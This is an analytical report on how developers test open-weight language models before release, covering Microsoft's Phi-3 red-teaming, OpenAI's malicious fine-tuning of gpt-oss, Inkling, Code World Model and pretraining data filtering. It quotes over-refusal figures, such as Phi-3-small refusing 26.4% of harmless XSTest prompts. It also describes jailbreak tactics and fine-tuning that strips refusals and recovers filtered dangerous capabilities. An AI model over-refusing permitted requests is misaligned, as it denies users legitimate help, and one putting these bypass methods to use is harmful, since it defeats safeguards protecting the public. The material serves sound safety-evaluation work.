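Developers of hosted models also leave time to respond to bad test results. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches outside customers. OpenAI says it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own standards. Delays are least disruptive before training begins, and according to 刘, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January so that it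 could improve its safeguards.

### Microsoft's break-fix cycle for Phi-3

Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) gives the most detailed early account of the repair rounds and calls the method a "break-fix" cycle. It covers Phi-3, a family of three small open-weight language models released in April 2024, the smallest of which could run on a phone.

Each round had five stages. The training team assembled examples of safe answers and trained the model on them, mixed with ordinary examples of good answers. It then ran a set of standard tests on several versions, each trained on a different mixture of data, and picked the most promising as release candidates. A separate Microsoft red team attacked those candidates. Finally, the training team turned the red team's findings into new examples for the next round. Choosing candidates first made sense because people who attack models by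 hand can't try every version.

The red team imitated two kinds of user. One was an ordinary chatbot user who asked directly for something harmful, in one message or over a longer conversation. The other knew some tricks, such as encoding the request, pasting in a known jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusals), or starting with innocent questions and escalating. Software generated and scored many of the attacks, and people checked the scores.

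Microsoft repeated the cycle "multiple times" but did not say how many. After several rounds, the models gave harmful answers to prompts the red team had used 75% less often, on average, than before safety training.

That is a large improvement, but the comparison is with models that had no safety training, so it does not separate the benefit of repeating the cycle from the benefit of doing it once. Microsoft says that a single round of fine-tuning would not have been enough, which is plausible, but the 75% figure is not evidence for it. The prompts also came from the team whose findings had guided the fixes. A better test would hold back some attacks until the end, so that the training team could not prepare for them.

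Repairs can also cause new faults, so each round needs a full set of tests. On XSTest, a public set of harmful and harmless prompts, Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the harmful prompts but also 26.4% of the harmless ones. Phi-3-medium refused 79.0% and 12.4%, respectively. A team that looked only at harmful prompts would prefer Phi-3-small and miss its higher rate of refusing reasonable requests. The tradeoff is not fixed, since Meta's Llama 3 model did better than Phi-3-medium on both measures, refusing 81.5% of the harmful prompts and only 2.4% of the harmless ones.

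The break-fix cycle resembles iterative deployment without the public. The red team looks for the failures that users would otherwise cause by accident or malice, and the training team corrects the model before anyone outside has a copy. Open-weight developers keep the benefits of iteration mainly this way, since the corrections reach everyone who later downloads the model. However, a red team tries a much smaller range of uses than the public would. Microsoft tested Phi-3 only in English, for example, whereas people would have used a popular chatbot in other languages on its first day.

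None of the red team's scenarios involved altering the weights. The cycle made Phi-3 safer for people who used it as Microsoft supplied it, but did not estimate what Phi-3 could do after someone trained it to stop refusing requests.

### What later developers report

OpenAI and Thinking Machines wrote less about rounds of repair for gpt-oss and Inkling than Microsoft had for Phi-3, and more about versions whose refusals they had deliberately removed. That emphasis suits models more capable than Phi-3, but it makes it harder to tell how often a test led to a repair. Thinking Machines gave outside testers access to Inkling before release, when their findings could still have changed the weights, but it reported the final verdicts and not any corrections made along the way.

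OpenAI disclosed one fault that it left in place. A company that builds a product on gpt-oss can give the model standing instructions, which it is supposed to follow even when a user tries to override them. In one test of this, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.780 out of 1 and the smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 0.639, against 0.917 for the hosted o4-mini. OpenAI said that it needed more research to understand the gap and that other developers could fine-tune the models to be more robust.

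Leaving that fault for others to repair is defensible, because the companies whose products it affects have good reason to fix it, unlike a fraudster who benefits from a missing refusal. Still, each company now has to do work that OpenAI could have done once for all of them. A developer that still has known faults after its repair rounds should at least identify the ones that nobody downstream will want to repair, and spend its remaining time on those.

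DeepSeek commissioned the Chinese safety organisation 安远AI (Concordia AI) to independently assess a version of its V4 Pro model. 程 reports that the assessment came out on 25 November 2026, but the model's name, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, suggests that the version dates from August. DeepSeek may have seen some results earlier. If not, the assessment came too late for that version and would have been more useful in the last six weeks of the calendar.

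### The rehearsal on o4-mini

OpenAI tried its most demanding test for gpt-oss, malicious fine-tuning, on o4-mini first. According to METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, OpenAI showed outside reviewers the preliminary results, a description of the training data and transcripts of the altered model's answers. The reviewers asked questions and recommended only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b.

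This order gave OpenAI a chance to find mistakes in its testing before the results mattered. For example, it found that it had been using an earlier version of ProtocolQA, a test in which a model has to find errors in laboratory protocols. That version overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed the problem and ran all the models again. It also added training data that resembled the test more closely, since an attacker who wanted a model to do this task well would presumably do the same.

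ProtocolQA mattered more than most tests because it was the only one of four biology evaluations in which o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline. METR notes that o3 was close to OpenAI's High threshold. If OpenAI had discovered the faulty version of ProtocolQA only after gpt-oss-120b had done alarmingly well on it, the correction would have looked like an excuse.

A rehearsal works best on a model that resembles the one to be released. o4-mini was a good choice because, as Wallace and colleagues found, it and gpt-oss performed similarly on general tests of ability. A developer without such a model could rehearse on another developer's open-weight model, which would at least expose errors in the questions and the grading.

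### Testing a near-final checkpoint

Wallace and colleagues ran all their evaluations on a "near-final checkpoint" rather than the exact weights that OpenAI published. The checkpoint had similar capabilities, but they warn that their numbers are not exactly comparable with those in the model card, which come from the release version. They presumably did this to save time, since malicious fine-tuning needs a fixed starting point and waiting for the final weights would have put the longest test at the end of the schedule.

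The shortcut is acceptable when the result is far below the threshold. In cybersecurity, every model scored 0% on simulated network attacks unless the researchers gave it hints, and minor late changes to the model were unlikely to change that. The biology results were closer. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on a test of practical know-how and below it on the other internal tests. Wallace and colleagues also report margins of error several points wide on some of their evaluations. A small difference between the two checkpoints could therefore have changed which model scored higher on one test without anyone noticing, though it probably would not have changed the overall conclusion.

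The developer can guard against this with fairly little extra work by running the quicker tests on both checkpoints and repeating the malicious fine-tuning if the scores differ by more than chance would explain. OpenAI ran its standard capability tests on the release version and confirmed that the unaltered model stayed below its thresholds. That partly addresses the problem, but the final weights could still respond differently to an attacker's training.

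The comparison models changed during testing too. According to OpenAI, it first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, but Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 were released before testing ended. OpenAI added both to its own biology tests, but SecureBio had already finished its analysis, so the outside results include neither. Under a marginal-risk standard, adding newly released models to the comparison can only help the developer. The developer should set a date after which new models no longer count, or at least report the result with and without them.

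### The postponements of June and July 2025

OpenAI announced its open-weight model in April 2025 and planned to release it before the end of June, but missed that date for a reason unrelated to safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer* reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said the research team had made unexpected progress that needed more time.

Postponing a release helps the safety team only if the weights stop changing. If the researchers use the extra weeks to make the model more capable, earlier test results become less informative and the safety team has more to do.

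OpenAI gave safety as the reason for the second postponement. On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, Altman wrote that OpenAI needed time "to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" (Phillips, *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*, South China Morning Post). He gave no new date. Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, wrote, "This one can't be deprecated" (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025).

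OpenAI published the weights on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned. Altman did not say which tests remained or whether an earlier result had worried the company, so the delay is weak evidence about the model. But OpenAI discovered only days before the launch that it needed several more weeks of testing, so it had probably left too little spare time in the schedule. Still, it postponed the launch even though it had already disappointed people once and Phillips presented the delay as a sign of its difficulty keeping up with Chinese rivals.

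Both delays were public because OpenAI had announced dates before it finished testing. A developer that keeps its release date private until it finishes the final tests can use its reserve time without embarrassment, and its staff will feel less pressure to accept a doubtful result.

### When a derived model can reuse old results

OpenAI faced a smaller version of the scheduling problem in October 2025, when it released the two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which label content according to a policy the user supplies. The company did not repeat the malicious fine-tuning on these models. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) says that OpenAI trained them without additional biological or cybersecurity data, so its earlier worst-case estimates also applied to them.

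OpenAI did repeat its chat safety tests, although the models are not meant for chatting. Anyone who downloads them can use them that way, and training a model to sort content may change how it answers ordinary questions. OpenAI was right to treat the two kinds of result differently, because fine-tuning for a new purpose can easily disturb a model's refusals but is less likely to teach it virology.

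The marginal risk is also small, since anyone could already download gpt-oss itself, and training it to apply a written content policy probably doesn't make it a better starting point for an attacker.

A developer cannot always apply the original model's capability estimates to a derived model just because the additional training included no biological or cybersecurity data. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss usually failed their cybersecurity exercises because of general weaknesses, such as managing time poorly, misusing tools and giving up too soon. Training on ordinary office and programming tasks could remove those weaknesses, which might make the model noticeably better at hacking. A developer that looked only for cybersecurity data would then wrongly keep the old estimate.

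Adding tools to a model can also make new tests necessary. In biology, most of the improvement from malicious fine-tuning came from removing refusals and from training with a web browser. A derived model that searches the web much better than gpt-oss therefore needs new biology tests, even if its developers added no biology training data. A version that accepts images also needs them, because it would no longer have the text-only restriction that OpenAI considered a limit on gpt-oss's usefulness in laboratory work.

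Compression reduces the precision of a model's weights so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. This is unlikely to make the model more capable, so an old worst-case estimate can usually stand as an upper limit, but the model's ordinary behaviour may get worse. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn, according to Help Net Security, that compressing, merging or fine-tuning a model can weaken its protections without reducing its performance on tasks. Someone who checks only that a compressed model still writes good code will miss the damage. OpenAI reduced this problem for gpt-oss by compressing most of the weights before the final phase of training, so the model learned its refusals in the form people would download. Anyone who compresses it further should test the refusals again.

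New languages also call for new tests of ordinary behaviour. When Microsoft released the multilingual Phi-3.5 models in August 2024, fluent speakers attacked one of them in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, with English for comparison. The model behaved similarly in all four languages, and in each one extended role-play could draw out sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* adds that safety training in English may transfer less well to languages with less training data, which the team had not tested extensively.

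Reusing test results becomes riskier with each successive derived model, because small changes add up. If a developer tests model A thoroughly, makes B from A and then makes C from B, it should compare C with A, the last model it tested thoroughly, and account for everything added since.

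## Measuring what an attacker could make of the model

Testing the weights a developer plans to publish shows how the model will behave for people who use it as released, but an attacker has no reason to leave it that way. To estimate the worst case, the developer has to modify the model as an attacker would and then test the result.

### What refusal rates leave out

One of OpenAI's biology tests for gpt-oss-120b shows how misleading a score for the released version can be. Gryphon Free Response asks long questions about creating a biological threat, and experts score about 20% on it. The released model scores about 0% because it refuses to answer. After Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals and gave the model more training in biology, it did better than the experts. The released model's score measured its willingness to answer, which an attacker can change fairly easily.

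Refusals also distort comparisons between models. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling scored 78.0% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 36.0% on the adversarial part of FORTRESS, a safety test on which higher scores are better. The difference matters to a company choosing a model for its customers, but it should largely disappear once someone has removed the refusals from both models.

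SecureBio met a related problem when it tested a more recent pre-release model on biology questions. Two of the models it used for comparison, Opus 4 and GPT 5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two of the tests, but SecureBio found that they beat the new model on the questions they did answer. Counting refusals as wrong answers would have made the stronger models look weaker. (They may have answered the easier questions, so the corrected comparison isn't perfect either.)

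Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation FAR.AI, use the term "safety gap" for the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them, and have published software to estimate it. A wide gap is a problem for a developer of open weights because it means that the model's good behaviour depends heavily on safeguards that attackers can remove.

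In malicious fine-tuning, the developer trains its own model as an attacker would. The developer may remove the model's refusals, as in a measurement of the safety gap, and then make the model better at the dangerous task. This is a form of elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's full ability in a test.

### The attacker OpenAI imitated

Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed for the calendar above, $1 million buys 500,000 chip-hours, almost a quarter of what OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b. That is enough for a lot of extra training, but not enough to train a comparable model from scratch. Few criminals have such a budget, though many companies and governments do.

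The researchers used OpenAI's own system for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of behaviour more likely. The attacker they were imitating would probably have a worse system.

They were weaker in another respect, because they did not repeat any pretraining and so could not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. METR points out that the study also left out better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and publishes the result. Even if the start-up meant no harm, an attacker could start from its model and avoid paying for the retraining.

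Wallace and colleagues described their training only in outline and did not release the altered weights. They judged that the outline would give attackers little help. That seems right, but outsiders cannot repeat the experiment exactly without more detail.

### Removing refusals and adding skills

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly 0%, and they could keep its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, about the same. An attacker could therefore remove the model's refusals without making it much less capable.

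For biology, the researchers then trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, because OpenAI's earlier work had shown that browsing raised biology scores substantially. They also trained it on specialist material, including public and in-house question sets and laboratory protocols with deliberate errors. Assembling some of this material took more expertise than a novice is likely to have, which fits the study's assumption that an expert would alter the model.

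The cybersecurity version was trained on 264 capture-the-flag exercises, most of them at high-school or university level. In each exercise, the model had to break into a deliberately vulnerable program or system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, to prove that it had succeeded. It could browse the web and use a terminal to run commands and standard security-testing software.

The researchers kept the professional-level exercises out of training and used them for the final test. A model trained on them might have remembered the solutions, and its score would then have been a poor measure of its ability to attack new targets. They used a separate set, Cybench, to decide when to stop training, because using the professional exercises for this would have unintentionally tuned the model to the final test.

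Browsing gave the model another way to cheat, since people publish solutions to old exercises online. The researchers blocked the sites where they found solutions and any page that contained a flag, and they saw no cheating in the model's use of the browser.

### The biology results

Wallace and colleagues ran four internal biology tests on the altered model. The expert scores below come from their paper and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

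| Test | Task | Expert score | Maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Answer long questions about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3, and too close to three open-weight rivals to separate |
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about unwritten know-how | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two expert scores, about level with o3 and Kimi K2 |
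| ProtocolQA | Find and fix errors in published protocols | 42% for the median expert, 54% for the higher baseline | Below both expert scores and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in protocols that are not online | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below the expert score and o3, clearly above the open-weight rivals |

The altered model was good at answering biology questions but much worse at working out why an experiment had failed. That weakness matters because a novice's experiments would presumably fail often. The model scored below OpenAI's expert marks on both troubleshooting tests, so the conclusion that it had not reached the High level in biology depends heavily on those tests.

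The two documents differ on Tacit Knowledge. OpenAI reports o3 as the highest scorer in the model card, but the altered model led by one point in the paper. The near-final checkpoint may explain the difference, which is too small to matter much.

Of the four results, the one on TroubleshootingBench fits least well with the claim that gpt-oss added little. Even before the malicious training, gpt-oss did better on this test than the open-weight rivals by more than chance would explain. OpenAI built the test from protocols that experts had used themselves and changed enough that nobody could find them online, so memorised answers are less likely to help on it than on the other tests. One strong result out of four does not overturn the general finding, but it is evidence that gpt-oss added something real in at least one skill.

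SecureBio provided an outside check with four tests covering work with human pathogens, molecular biology, troubleshooting in virology, and rare expert knowledge. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and, as described earlier, slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528. SecureBio also tried longer tasks, such as biological design, and attacked the model by hand. OpenAI reports that, overall, SecureBio found the altered model less reliable than o3 and its answers less deep.

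The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), published later by a competitor, Meta, gives an idea of the uncertainty. It includes scores for the unaltered gpt-oss-120b on three of SecureBio's tests, with 95% confidence intervals.

| SecureBio test | Unaltered gpt-oss-120b | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogens Capabilities Test | 48.1% ± 8.8 | 31% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions only | 40.7% ± 8.3 | 22% |
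| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 47.4% ± 6.2 | 33% |

Each of these margins is wider than the 3 to 5 point gap between the altered gpt-oss and DeepSeek's model. OpenAI reduced the uncertainty by averaging over four tests and asking both models the same questions, but chance could still account for much of a lead that small.

The expert scores also suggest that beating human experts is a poor criterion for deciding whether a model can be released. Even without malicious training, gpt-oss-120b beat the experts on all three tests, yet OpenAI judged it to be below its High threshold. Either these tests are easier than the work that matters or OpenAI set the threshold too high. The poor troubleshooting results favour the first explanation but do not rule out the second.

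### The cybersecurity results

The extra training achieved much less in cybersecurity. OpenAI reports that the altered model scored 3 percentage points below o3 on the professional exercises. It may have done slightly better than the original gpt-oss, but the difference was within the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues label their margins as 95% intervals but describe a calculation that covers only the middle 90%, so true 95% intervals would be somewhat wider.

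Every model scored 0% without hints on the simulated network attacks, known as cyber ranges. The five scenarios, four easy and one of medium difficulty, each required the model to chain several steps into a complete attack. The paper mentions some success with hints, but the model card reports that no model solved any scenario even with them.

Wallace and colleagues explain the small improvement convincingly. Removing refusals and adding the browser had produced most of the gain in biology, but they did not help with cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks. Even after training with a browser, the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. The researchers also trained it on another model's successful solutions and had it choose the best of several possible next steps, but none of these additions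 gained more than four points.

This is good evidence that an attacker could not have made gpt-oss a capable hacker just by giving it more hacking exercises. It is weaker evidence about an attacker who improved the software around the model, because a program that tracked the model's progress and divided up the work might have corrected some of the general weaknesses described earlier. The researchers say they used only simple tools of this kind and that other groups have had better results with more elaborate ones.

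### Counting attempts

An attacker whose first attempt fails can often try again. Suppose a model solves a hacking task in 5% of single attempts, and attempts are independent. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so it has about a 40% chance of solving the task at least once in ten attempts.

Evaluators use pass@*k* to mean the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. If the chance of success in one attempt is *p*, pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

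Suppose a developer has 40 such tasks and will withhold the weights if the model solves 20% or more of them. The model solves about 2 tasks (5%) with one attempt at each, which passes the test, but about 16 (40%) with ten attempts at each, which fails it. A percentage threshold is therefore incomplete without a number of attempts, and a developer who chooses that number after seeing the results can determine whether the model passes.

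Independence is a strong assumption. The model might instead solve the same 2 tasks every time and never solve the other 38. Its average would still be 5%, but ten attempts would solve no more tasks than one, so it would pass. Real models usually fall between these extremes, because they tend to repeat some of their mistakes.

Wallace and colleagues allow for this by replacing *k* in the formula with *k*^α. An α of 1 means the attempts are independent, and a lower α means each new attempt adds less. The table applies both versions to a task with a 5% success rate, using an α of 0.5 only as an illustration.

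| Attempts | Independent attempts (α = 1) | Similar attempts (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 11% |
| 10 | 40% | 15% |
| 20 | 64% | 20% |
| 50 | 92% | 30% |

The model in the example fails the 20% bar at the fifth attempt if the attempts are independent, and at the 19th if they are similar. A developer must run the tasks many times to find out which column is more accurate.

For the professional exercises, Wallace and colleagues fitted their formula to the available scores and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75%. This extrapolation could be well off. They add that a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when privately searching open-source code for flaws, but that making as many against a live system would probably attract attention. The right number of attempts therefore depends on the kind of attack as well as the attacker's budget.

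Repeated attempts also help only if the attacker can recognise success. This is easy in a capture-the-flag exercise, because the model either finds the flag or does not. In biology, a wrong protocol may look exactly like a right one until somebody has spent weeks testing it in a laboratory. An attacker could ask the model many times and take the most common answer, but when Wallace and colleagues tried this on the Tacit Knowledge questions, the score did not rise. Counting attempts therefore matters more for the cybersecurity bar than for the biology one.

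A score of zero also doesn't rule out occasional success. OpenAI ran 30 trials of each cyber-range evaluation. If a model fails all 30 trials of a scenario, its true success rate could still be nearly 10% per attempt, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who tried 12 times would succeed about 70% of the time. If the model fails every trial in all five scenarios, its success rate is unlikely to be that high in all of them, but it could still be that high in any one.

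### From test scores to "small added risk"

Wallace and colleagues conclude that the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss was small. Their method has several flaws, which do not all bias the result in the same direction.

| Flaw | Effect on the estimate of what gpt-oss can do | Effect on the estimate of what its release adds |
|---|---|---|
| The rival open-weight models received no malicious training | None | Too high |
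| Two rivals appeared too late for SecureBio's tests | None | Too high in those tests |
| OpenAI's training system was probably better than an attacker's | Too high | Too high |
| The training data were limited and the tools simple | Too low | Probably too low |
| Tools and training methods improve after release | Too low | Uncertain, since rivals improve too |
| Benchmarks stand in for real harm | Could be either | Could be either |

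The unequal treatment of the rival models is the most reassuring flaw, because it probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead. Wallace and colleagues compared the models as released, without browsing, and found that on most biology tests some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

SecureBio's tests did not include Qwen 3 Thinking or Kimi K2. This has the same effect, because both models were competitive with the altered gpt-oss in OpenAI's follow-up tests.

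However, because OpenAI's training and tools were limited, an attacker with better data might get more out of the model than OpenAI did. The cybersecurity exercises, for example, included plenty of cryptography but no real examples of previously unknown software flaws.

Improvements after release are harder to allow for. A year later, somebody may write a better program for managing long tasks, which anyone with a copy of gpt-oss can then use. OpenAI's result therefore underestimates what the model will ever be able to do. The comparison with DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models is less affected, because people can use the same program with those models too. A developer relying on an absolute threshold therefore needs a wider safety margin for future tools than one relying on marginal risk.

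Benchmarks are the most serious difficulty, because nobody knows how large their error is or whether they overstate or understate the danger. A high score may overstate it, since a novice also needs materials, manual skill and to know what to ask. But the model may also help in ways that no test measured, such as encouraging a discouraged person to keep trying for months, and then the score would understate the danger.

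There is some evidence that the scores reflect more than skill at taking tests. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Cai (2025) reports that his team has validated AI-generated protocols in real laboratories. This shows that such protocols can work, but not how far a novice would get with them, and skilled laboratory workers may not need much help from a model.

Capability scores do not measure some effects of a release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones. This could matter even if gpt-oss had no biological capability, because it comes from the same company as OpenAI's hosted models and shares much of their safety training. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that capability scores also leave out the differences in hardware needs and ease of fine-tuning discussed earlier.

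There is fairly good evidence that, as far as these tests could measure, gpt-oss did not give people much more dangerous capability in mid-2025 than they could already download. The evidence about harm is weaker. In the abstract for the 2026 ICLR conference, Wallace and colleagues say they believe the "net new harm" from the release is limited. They may be right, but a small rise in capability leads to a small rise in harm only if attackers were not already close to succeeding, and benchmark scores cannot show whether they were.

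### Inkling's refusal-suppressed versions

Thinking Machines made a simpler estimate for Inkling. It fine-tuned versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then ran them on its tests of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cybersecurity capabilities. Thinking Machines reports that these versions provided no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. Its model cards also describe tests of "refusal-suppressed variants", which are apparently the same tests.

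This corresponds to the first stage of OpenAI's study. Thinking Machines does not report training the variants further in biology or hacking, so the result is closer to a measurement of the safety gap than to a full worst case. It shows what an attacker would get from removing the refusals alone.

OpenAI's results suggest how much the missing stage might matter. In cybersecurity, extra training barely helped gpt-oss. In biology, much of the improvement came from removing refusals, which Thinking Machines covered, and from browsing, which it may not have. Inkling is already good at searching the web, scoring 77.1% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, when it had help managing long searches. An attacker might therefore not need to train it to browse, so it matters whether the altered versions had a browser during the biology tests, but Thinking Machines does not say.

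The company also did not publish scores for the altered versions, margins of error or the attacker's budget, so readers have to take "comparable" on trust. OpenAI's paper is far from complete, but it includes enough detail for readers to find the weak points in its argument.

Testing both models separately was a good decision. The compressed version of Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of memory spread over several data-centre chips, while Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) lists a compressed version that runs on a single Nvidia B300. The smaller model is also slightly better at some programming tasks, scoring 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, against Inkling's 77.6%. A developer that tested only its largest model and assumed the smaller one was safer could have missed that it was cheaper to misuse and no worse at writing code.

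### Code World Model and the inexpert attacker

Meta did not test malicious fine-tuning when it assessed Code World Model, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters that writes and reasons about computer code. In its report, dated 11 May 2026, Meta says it assumed a malicious user who is "not an expert in large language model development" and so would not retrain the model. It calls fine-tuning a valuable direction and intends to explore it in future evaluations.

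The person who misuses a model need not be the one who retrained it, so the assumption about the user, though it may well be true, does not justify the omission. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that one modification can give many users access to a model with weakened safeguards.

The omission probably matters less in biology than in cybersecurity. Meta compared Code World Model with gpt-oss-120b and two other open-weight models, and Code World Model was well behind the best of them in biology. For example, it scored 23.8% on SecureBio's virology test, compared with 40.7% for gpt-oss-120b. Malicious training would have to raise that score by about 17 points to match a model that people can already download, and the same training would improve the other models too.

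In cybersecurity there was no such gap. Meta gave each model ten attempts at each exercise, with a limit of 15 minutes per attempt.

| Test | Code World Model | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench exercises solved, out of 40 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Meta's own exploitation exercises solved, out of 12 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Practice machines fully compromised, out of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

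Each of Cybench's 40 exercises is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the benchmark cannot reliably rank the top three models. A little extra training could have put Code World Model in front. OpenAI found that such training achieved little for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues attribute this partly to the extensive training in general computer tasks that gpt-oss had already received, so another model might have more room to improve.

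Meta also noticed what it calls "soft refusals" by gpt-oss-120b, which sometimes described in general terms how to solve an exercise without doing it. This may have lowered gpt-oss-120b's score and made Code World Model look stronger by comparison than it was. Such an error is on the cautious side, because it would overstate the risk that Code World Model adds beyond existing models. The possibility of error is still a reason to remove refusals from every model in the comparison, which would have required far fewer resources than the full OpenAI procedure.

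Meta concluded that Code World Model was unlikely to increase risks meaningfully beyond those of existing open models. Its published evidence makes that conclusion plausible for the model as released. Meta's biology results also provide some indirect reassurance about what an attacker could make from the model, but its cybersecurity results provide very little.

### Models trained on biological data

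Two months after the release of gpt-oss, a worst-case study of open-weight bio-foundation models reported a less reassuring result. These models learn from biological sequences, such as DNA, roughly as language models learn from text. Nobody asks them questions in ordinary language, so they have no refusals to remove. Their developers have instead tried to keep them safe by leaving dangerous sequences out of the training data.

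*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) introduces BioRiskEval, a set of tests of whether filtering training data works against an attacker. The researchers fine-tuned models trained on filtered data and checked whether the abilities they gained extended to unseen sequences. They also used probing, which extracts information from a model's internal calculations rather than its normal output. They found that attackers may still be able to recover the harmful capabilities with either method. A low score on the filtered model, like the zero on Gryphon Free Response, was therefore a poor guide to what an attacker could get from it.

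## Checking which safeguards last once others hold the weights

The BioRiskEval result also matters for language models. Before a release, a developer needs to know how well each safeguard would hold up against someone who has the weights and wants to remove it, because a safeguard that works perfectly on the day of release can still be very easy to remove. A safeguard's durability is the amount of data, computing and skill someone would need to restore the dangerous ability.

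### What goes out with the weights

Service-layer safeguards stay behind on the provider's servers, which is why DeepSeek also tests its candidates for open release without them.

Refusal training is part of the weights, so everyone who downloads the model gets it. Most people will leave it alone, and it protects them and their customers from accidents. But Wallace and colleagues removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals without making the model much less capable, and other people have since published altered copies. Thinking Machines cites research showing that refusals depend heavily on one pattern in the model's internal activity and on the first few fragments of its answer, which helps explain why an attacker can remove them so easily with small changes. The company concludes that developers of open weights cannot treat refusals as a durable safeguard.

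Two other methods might last longer. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. The developer can also use tamper-resistant training, which is meant to disrupt the model's handling of a dangerous subject in ways that are hard for an attacker to repair.

### Putting a number on durability

The cleanest measurement compares two versions of the same model, one with the safeguard and one without. The developer tests both versions for dangerous knowledge, then attacks the protected one by fine-tuning it for longer and longer, recording how far its score rises. If *U* is the unprotected model's score, *P* the protected model's score before the attack and *A* its score afterwards, the share of the ability recovered is (*A* − *P*) / (*U* − *P*).

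Suppose the unprotected model scores 60% and the protected one 30%. An attacker then trains the protected model in steps, adjusting its weights after each batch of examples. If 100 steps raise its score to 57%, the attacker has recovered 27 of the 30 missing points, or 90%, and the safeguard is nearly worthless. If the score has reached only 36% after 10,000 steps, the attacker has recovered 20%. The developer could then define durability as the minimum resources an attacker needs to recover, say, 80% of the missing points.

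The difficult part is finding the attack that needs the fewest resources. A developer can try only the attacks it thinks of, and an outsider may later think of a better one, so the developer's measurement is an upper limit on the resources an attacker needs. The developer should try several methods and settings and report the result that is best for the attacker, not the average. It should also fine-tune the model on harmless text, because ordinary customisation can break some safeguards without any skill or bad intent on the user's part.

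It helps to report separately how much data, computing and skill an attack requires. An attacker with money can easily rent computing but may struggle to buy data that only experts can produce. Skill is a weaker barrier than it seems, because one skilled person can publish the restored model for everyone else to use.

If the safeguard acts during pretraining, making the unprotected version requires a second pretraining run, which would cost about $4.2 million for the hypothetical model in the calendar above. The developer could compare two much smaller models instead, but would then have to assume that the result also holds for the large one. For a safeguard added after pretraining, the developer can usually save money by using an earlier checkpoint as the unprotected version.

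### Filtering the pretraining data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for biology. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion word fragments. They trained one model on all the data and the others on filtered versions.

To build the filter, the researchers had an AI model extract specialised terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. The strong filter removed any training document that contained at least two of these terms. That removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase, which used more specialised material. A weaker version ran the flagged documents from the final phase through a small classifier, which restored about half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

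The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless knowledge related to biological threats. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

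The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the same 24,453 documents, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best existing methods. This test is demanding in one respect, because the attacker had the exact documents the researchers used to build the filter.

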